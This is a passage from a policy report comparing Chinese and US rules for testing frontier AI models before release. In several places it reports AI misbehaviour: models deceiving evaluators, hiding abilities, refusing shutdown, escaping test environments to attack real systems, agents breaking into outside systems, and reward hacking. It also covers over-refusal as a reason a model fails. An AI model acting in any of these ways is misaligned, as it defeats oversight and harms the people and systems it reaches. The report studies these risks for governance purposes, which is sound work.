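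Providers must check their training data too. If more than 5 percent of the content from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", they may not use that source. Under the appendix, providers must then manually check at least 4,000 items of each type of filtered data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They must also use software to check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean.

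### One service that passes and one that fails

Suppose two providers test their services with the smallest samples allowed, and that their documents and content labels are in order.

| Result | Service A | Service B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by people | 930 | 970 | At least 900 |
| Clean answers out of 1,000, checked by software | 945 | 975 | At least 900 |
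| Refusals of 300 questions it should refuse | 288 | 297 | At least 285 |
| Refusals of 300 questions it should answer | 12 | 24 | At most 15 |

Service A passes. Service B gives fewer bad answers and refuses more of the dangerous questions, but it fails because it also refuses 8 percent of the harmless ones, and the appendix requires a model to achieve every expected result. Service B's provider would have to make the model less cautious and test it again.

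Chance can also affect the result near the limit. A model that gives clean answers to 89 percent of such questions in the long run would still reach 900 out of 1,000 about one time in six. Requiring two checks makes a lucky pass less likely.

A larger weakness is that providers can prepare for the questions. The standard suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test again, but it does not require them to exclude those questions from the bank used in the final assessment. A high score may then show only that the model has learned the bank, although the monthly updates recommended in the appendix reduce this problem a little. The method also does not require testers to rephrase a refused question or press the model over several turns.

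### Dangerous abilities

The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. A tester could count instructions for a nerve agent as a danger to national security or to someone's health, but no rule requires a question about nerve agents. The test also records how often a model gives a bad answer, not how dangerous its abilities are. A model that can break into a power company's network passes if its answers to the sampled questions are acceptable. The standard requires security audits and searches for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), but these protect the model from attackers and do not measure its ability to attack others.

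Chinese authorities have addressed catastrophic AI risks mainly through guidance. In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework that included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and listed the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that influential government-linked technical bodies, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei took part in the work. The framework therefore probably reflects broad expert opinion, but TC260 cannot fine anyone for ignoring it.

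The CAC may prefer this arrangement. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC was in no hurry to issue further binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework discusses models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse to shut down. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. A section on cybersecurity covers AI agents that start attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The filing test omits these subjects but may include them later, because in China such a framework can feed into national standards and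 then into rules for each industry, as OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) explains.

Developers can also use a voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. The first version, published in July 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. The framework is much closer to a test for dangerous capabilities than the national standard is.

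Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, promising among other things to red-team their models before release. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that DeepSeek later released the weights of its v3.2 model with no documented safety testing, and that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy. The post argues for making such policies compulsory. A company may have tested a model without publishing any record of it, but outsiders then cannot check whether it kept its promise.

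### New rules in 2026

Regulators added several binding rules in 2026, though most of them deal with problems other than testing before release. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes a regulation that took effect on 15 July and covers human-like services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, must get a parent's consent for users under 14, and must intervene when a user is in danger, for instance from suicidal thoughts.

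The newsletter also covers measures on ethics review from April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. This review comes before filing and may cover research that never becomes a public service. However, a committee that approves a project at the start cannot know what the finished model will be able to do.

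In May 2026, the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. China has also started to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety. If that standard requires tests before release, it could introduce China's first binding test for loss of control.

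| Document | Main subject | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | Assessment and filing of public services | Yes |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Content, refusals and training data | Not by itself; reviewers use it in filing |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and 3.0 (2025, 2026) | Wide range, including cyberattacks and loss of control | No |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025, 2026) | Dangerous capabilities, with warning lines and limits | No |
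| AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Red teaming and other company practices | No |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Review of projects before they proceed | Yes |
| Regulation on human-like services (2026) | Emotional dependence and protection of minors | Yes |
| Policy on agents (2026) | Control over agents' behaviour | Policy demands, with no known penalty of their own |
| Agent safety standard (in drafting) | Agent safety | Yes, once in force |

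China has bodies that could carry out deeper tests. In February 2025, several institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to a second paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies can register for safety assessments run by the research institute CAICT. A major state-backed testing body has also added frontier risks and agent safety to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But the Interim Measures do not require developers to give any of these bodies a model before release.

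Some Chinese experts want to go further. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026, whose writing group came largely from Beijing research institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also says developers should set the danger thresholds in advance.

### Safety as compliance

Whether companies run such tests voluntarily depends on how they see safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society found that China's frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Misuse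 for weapons received little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

Graylin's account fits the filing test well, because a company that only wants to comply has little reason to look for dangers outside the 31 risks. But he bases it on private conversations with mostly unnamed people, some of whom had an interest in what they told him. Several argued that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests, which is also an argument for lifting the limits.

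Concordia AI's tests for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of its monitoring platform in July, so some of the rise could come from changes to the tests.

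Some evidence also goes against Graylin's view. In September and October 2026, the same newsletter reported several steps that the national standard does not require: a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi models, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

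However, the companies may have been preparing for rules they expected. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. His remarks and the new framework suggest that regulators had widened their attention since the July conference. The evidence best supports a limited version of Graylin's finding, in which Chinese companies must still mostly demonstrate compliance before release, but some now do more.

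### Open weights

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the filing rule fits this practice poorly. The national standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through an interactive interface, a programmable interface or similar means. A company that only posts weights for others to download does not clearly meet this definition. Someone who downloads the weights and uses them to run a public chatbot in mainland China is a provider and must file or register. A user abroad, or a firm that runs the model only for its staff, does not have to.

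Developers often open their own service before releasing a model's weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Filing such a service can give the regulator test results before the weights appear, but those results describe the model with its refusals intact. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 of its framework that users of open models can remove such safeguards. The national standard requires a security module and a channel for updates for models that run on a user's own device, but a freely copied file is not guaranteed to have either.

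The Chinese government has so far tolerated the open release of model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the open distribution of these models an unacceptable risk. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in Shanghai that they felt no pressure to keep their weights closed.

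Export policy may become a stronger constraint than filing. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). By October, China had introduced new export controls, though AI Safety in China did not expect them to end open releases. Such controls can stop a developer from publishing a model, but officials can apply them to keep technology from competitors without first testing whether the model is dangerous.

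### The example model under the Chinese rules

If the example model's developer opens the hosted service to the mainland public, it must assess the service and file it, because a general chatbot can influence public opinion. It need not file if it offers the service only in other countries or uses the model internally. The model's training compute and the developer's revenue do not affect the filing duty.

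The developer would run the test itself, with full access to its own model. It would compile at least 3,000 questions across the three banks, have people check at least 1,000 answers, and correct the model if it missed a pass mark. A large company could do this within a month, but the provincial office and the CAC might not finish their reviews in that time, so the company would have to be ready to postpone the launch. If it launched before they finished, it would risk being ordered to suspend the service.

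Even after a completed filing, the authorities would have no measurement of whether the model could help a user build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. When the developer later published the weights, the Interim Measures would not clearly require another test, although the new export controls might restrict the release.

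## The US AI Action Plan and federal testing by agreement

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report safety test results to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Since then, federal testing has depended on voluntary agreements with companies. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to test frontier models before release.

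### The reporting duty of 2023

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where a statute gives the president that power. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, as the Mercatus Center, a George Mason University research centre, explains.

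Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The tests covered subjects including whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

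The testing requirement in section 4.2 was weak, although the Mercatus Center describes the section as imposing both testing and reporting requirements. Until the government issued guidance on red teaming, developers had to report the results of whatever tests they had run on these dangers, so a developer that had run none had nothing to report. The order set no pass mark and gave no official the power to stop a release. It also probably applied to few finished models, if any, because the largest training runs seem to have passed 10^26 FLOP only in 2025. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

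Trump called the reporting requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, according to CIO Dive. His administration published its own strategy six months later.

### What the Action Plan says about evaluation

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" in AI and sets out how the federal government should help American companies win it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Nearly all are tasks for agencies. In its entry *2025 AI Action Plan*, the AGORA database of AI laws and policies therefore classes the plan as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

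Two passages of the plan concern evaluation. In the first, the White House calls for an "evaluations ecosystem" and describes evaluations as a way to measure the reliability and performance of AI in regulated industries. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* notes that federal agencies would get guidelines for evaluating their own use of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would bring companies and researchers together to develop new measures. A hospital regulator could use such work to check whether a diagnostic tool is accurate, but it has little to do with testing whether a new model can attack a power grid.

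In the second passage, on frontier models, the White House warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) singles out this warning for praise. The plan assigns CAISI, part of NIST, to evaluate these risks in partnership with developers and agencies that have relevant expertise. CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions are also to build the tests and keep them up to date.

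The White House justifies this work by saying that American models are ahead, so foreign adversaries will soon have the same dangerous capabilities. On this reasoning, an evaluation is useful to the government even if the developer releases the model unchanged, because officials learn what to defend against.

The plan is clearer than China's 2017 plan about who tests, and it also names the main dangers to test for. It offers little on the other four questions. It sets no threshold of compute or ability for "frontier" and defines no result as too dangerous. Because it relies on "partnership", the timing of a test and the depth of access are left to negotiation. It prescribes no consequence for a model that does badly and no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part. The law firm Steptoe, in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, found that most of the safety measures were guidance,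 standards and voluntary evaluations, though it expected some binding rules on national security to follow.

### Testing by agreement

When the White House published the plan, CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. They allowed NIST to examine major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. However, the Action Plan had recommended this kind of testing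 ten months earlier.

Under the agreements, developers may give evaluators a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Evaluators can also work in classified settings, where they may use secret information to write the questions and grade the answers.

CAISI has few specialists in weapons or intelligence, so it draws on other agencies through a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The group's members come from agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so its scientists can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct. Most private testers could not do this and would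 not be allowed to try.

CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations. Outsiders cannot tell from that number how many took place before release, how long each lasted, or whether any developer changed or delayed a model as a result. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The May 2026 expansion brought the number of companies to five, but Meta was not among them. The secrecy has some justification, since a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone design one. But the government could publish the models' names and the test dates without that risk.

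NIST is not a regulator. It cannot fine developers or order them to postpone a launch, and they can disregard CAISI's findings.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first gave the model to roughly 50 organisations, though no federal rule would have stopped it from releasing it to everyone.

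The administration then spent weeks debating whether to require a review. An early draft of an executive order would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft set a review period of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers considered too long. Trump cancelled a planned signing in May because he feared the order would be too burdensome, and for several days opponents including the investor David Sacks and Elon Musk seemed to have stopped it, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by the blogger thezvi. Trump signed a version on 2 June. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut from 90 days to 30 as the most important change, and as a compromise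 between officials worried about national security and those opposed to regulation.

The text is in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, with most of those tasks due within 30 days. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a voluntary channel, in consultation with NIST and several White House officials. The channel has four steps:

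1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides where the threshold lies.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
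4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers access for a week is still using the channel as intended. This access period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. A company that follows the whole sequence gives banks or power companies time to repair weaknesses before ordinary users, including criminals, can get the model. This helps even if the government's own tests find nothing new.

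The channel covers less than the Action Plan because only cyber abilities count towards the threshold. It would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The new order involves deeper testing than the one Trump revoked, but a weaker legal duty.

| Question | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for biological data | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
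| Who tests? | The developer | Federal agencies |
| When, and with what access? | Continuing reports, with no government access to the model | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Against what standard? | Federal guidance on red teaming, without a pass mark | Classified benchmarks |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing prescribed | Nothing prescribed |
| With what legal force? | A duty to report | None, because participation is voluntary |

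Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says dangers could go undetected if a major developer does not take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

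### A framework that few can read

Agencies finished the framework by the August deadline, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August officials went through it with companies in Washington. They did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which cited three people familiar with the discussions. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

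Keeping the benchmarks secret is easier to defend than keeping the procedure secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them while it kept the underlying ability. But officials could explain how a company applies, who receives the results, and how they choose trusted partners without revealing the questions. The order contains no criteria for choosing those partners. A company outside the briefings would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' concern that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

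Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the tests would change little for companies with CAISI agreements. But the order has the NSA decide which models are covered and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role.

### Blocking a model without a test rule

In the same month as the voluntary order, the administration issued an export control directive on two Anthropic models. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. In AI, the government had used them mainly for advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one model, a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to it.

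The directive did not formally contradict the June order. The order's clause against mandatory licensing applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The government had therefore promised not to turn the voluntary channel into a licensing system, but it had kept older powers that could take a model off the market.

A directive restricting exports of a single company's model is harder for a developer to plan for than a testing requirement with a published scope and pass mark. Officials can issue one without publishing a threshold or testing the model first, and they can do so after launch, when customers already depend on the service.

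The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer that fears a directive has a reason to join voluntary testing early and fix what the testers find, but also a reason to stay away, because a strong result on a classified hacking test might lead officials to block the model. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how the government treats the first companies that report worrying results.

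### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That summer, several companies' AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls and audits. Companies are to monitor models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work. The other two layers are an independent outside auditor and a committee of the company's board.

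The accord includes Meta, which was not among CAISI's five partners in May, and covers biological and chemical dangers that the June order leaves out. But the auditors work for companies, and the accord does not give a federal agency access to an unreleased model. Trump described the commitments as "morally binding" and the approach as self-policing. No court could enforce the accord, though a company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise to the president, which might hurt it in other ways.

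Crowell & Moring reads the accord as a retreat from the government scrutiny that Trump ordered in June. That reading is too strong if the June arrangement still operates, since a company can hire an auditor and also give the NSA access. The accord does suggest that the White House would prefer the main responsibility for scrutiny to lie outside government.

Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton said it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Such reports would complement testing before release but could not replace it, because they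 come after something has gone wrong. The vice chair, Scott Kupor, went further but did not announce a rule. He said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that developers must test before release and that the government should be able to verify their claims, perhaps through auditors who report to company boards.

### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would turn the voluntary arrangements into law. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closest to a full testing requirement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its terms. The Commerce Department would define the covered models by regulation. Before the first release, and again after any substantial modification, a developer would have to give the NSA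 access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would then have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would end up approving models by default. Congress would therefore have to fund enough evaluators as well as pass the bill.

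Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would give the government a much narrower power to block models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The draft would therefore protect companies like Anthropic against directives such as the one in June,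 which is relevant when judging the company's support for regulation.

Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would also override state AI laws. Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In the House, Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November to add broader incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

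None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January 2027. Their 56 Senate seats leave them short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump could veto anything that passes. Support from Republicans such as Lawler therefore matters more than the size of the Democratic majority.

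### Delay and classified knowledge

The main objection to government review is that it delays releases. Developers now release new models every few months, so a 90-day hold could take up much of the time a model is at the front of the market. Kupor argues that other countries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down. Trump made the same complaint about the 2023 order, although that order only required reports and would hardly have delayed anyone.

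Supporters of government testing answer that nobody else can do the job. Gottheimer says outside organisations can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point is strongest for weapons tests, where much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. The NSA also knows of software weaknesses it has not made public, so it can better judge whether a model has found something that would help an attacker. Secret knowledge is less useful in tests for loss of control.

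The delay depends heavily on the length of the review. Thirty days is enough time for evaluations nearly as long as the longest that Charnock and colleagues describe, so a month may be enough for serious work if the agencies have their tests ready. The company can also prepare its launch during the review, which reduces the delay. If it gives testers access even earlier, the delay may disappear, but the released version may then differ from the tested one.

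A second objection applies regardless of the number of days. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that if the government helps choose who gets early access, the administration could use that power against companies it is in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reports. His worry is more than theoretical. Shortly before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the decision. A classified threshold makes the problem worse because outsiders could not tell an honest finding from a political one. Publishing the criteria and giving companies a right of appeal to a court would reduce the danger without revealing any test questions.

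Some people who want more oversight also disliked the June order. While the order seemed dead, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, agreed that its particular regime was probably worse than nothing, according to thezvi. Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, favours a federal law on frontier models instead. The case for classified testing is good, but it supports a law with clear limits at least as well as it supports an unpublished framework that gives officials broad discretion.

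### The example model under federal rules

The developer of the example model can release it next month without any federal test. Under the 2023 order, the developer would have had to report its red-team results, because the model's training compute of 2×10^26 FLOP is twice that order's threshold. The 2026 federal rules impose no duties based on training compute or company revenue. State laws on frontier developers may still impose requirements on the developer.

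If the developer chose to cooperate, it could offer CAISI a version with reduced safeguards, or ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model. The order sets no deadline for the government to answer. If the NSA decided that the model's cyber abilities exceeded the threshold, a full 30 days of access would use up the month before launch, and early access for trusted partners would delay the public release further. A developer in a hurry could offer a shorter period or decline.

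Declining the review could have consequences. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) notes that the review may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The government could also decide that the model is too dangerous to remain available and use export controls, whether or not anyone has tested it.

Publishing the weights requires no federal permission either. The clause against licensing in the June order expressly covers the "publication" and "distribution" of models. If officials found a serious danger after the weights were published, they could still make the company suspend its hosted service, but they could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

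## US state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the largest AI models to assess catastrophic risks and publish how they handle those risks. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the White House has opposed most state regulation of AI since it published the Action Plan in July 2025. The three laws come closer to a testing requirement than any federal rule, although they let developers choose most of the tests.

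### Federal attempts to override the states

Pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, normally requires an act of Congress. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The White House included two milder measures in the Action Plan later that month. It recommended that agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when distributing AI funds, and limit funding where state rules might make the money less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's work. Yet the plan shares some aims with the state bills, including better evaluations, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center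 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out.

Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override existing and future state laws.

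These measures did not repeal any state law, but federal pressure can affect what states pass. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by another Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI.

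In December 2026, federal pre-emption of state AI laws remains a proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one version in June. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's rewrite, outlined on 19 November, would instead override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

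### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

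The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before deployment, and how it uses outside evaluators.

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. These categories are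 much closer to the main dangers that evaluators look for than the 31 risks in China's filing test are.

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

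A smaller company that trains a frontier model has much lighter duties. It must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not a risk assessment. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. The size threshold is based on revenue, not investment, so a well-funded start-up could release a very capable model in its first year without having to publish a risk assessment.

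### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the original article with a new one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

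The main differences concern reporting and enforcement, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Main duties apply to | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue of $500 million or more |
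| Published by launch | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | The same |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, through the courts | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
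| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

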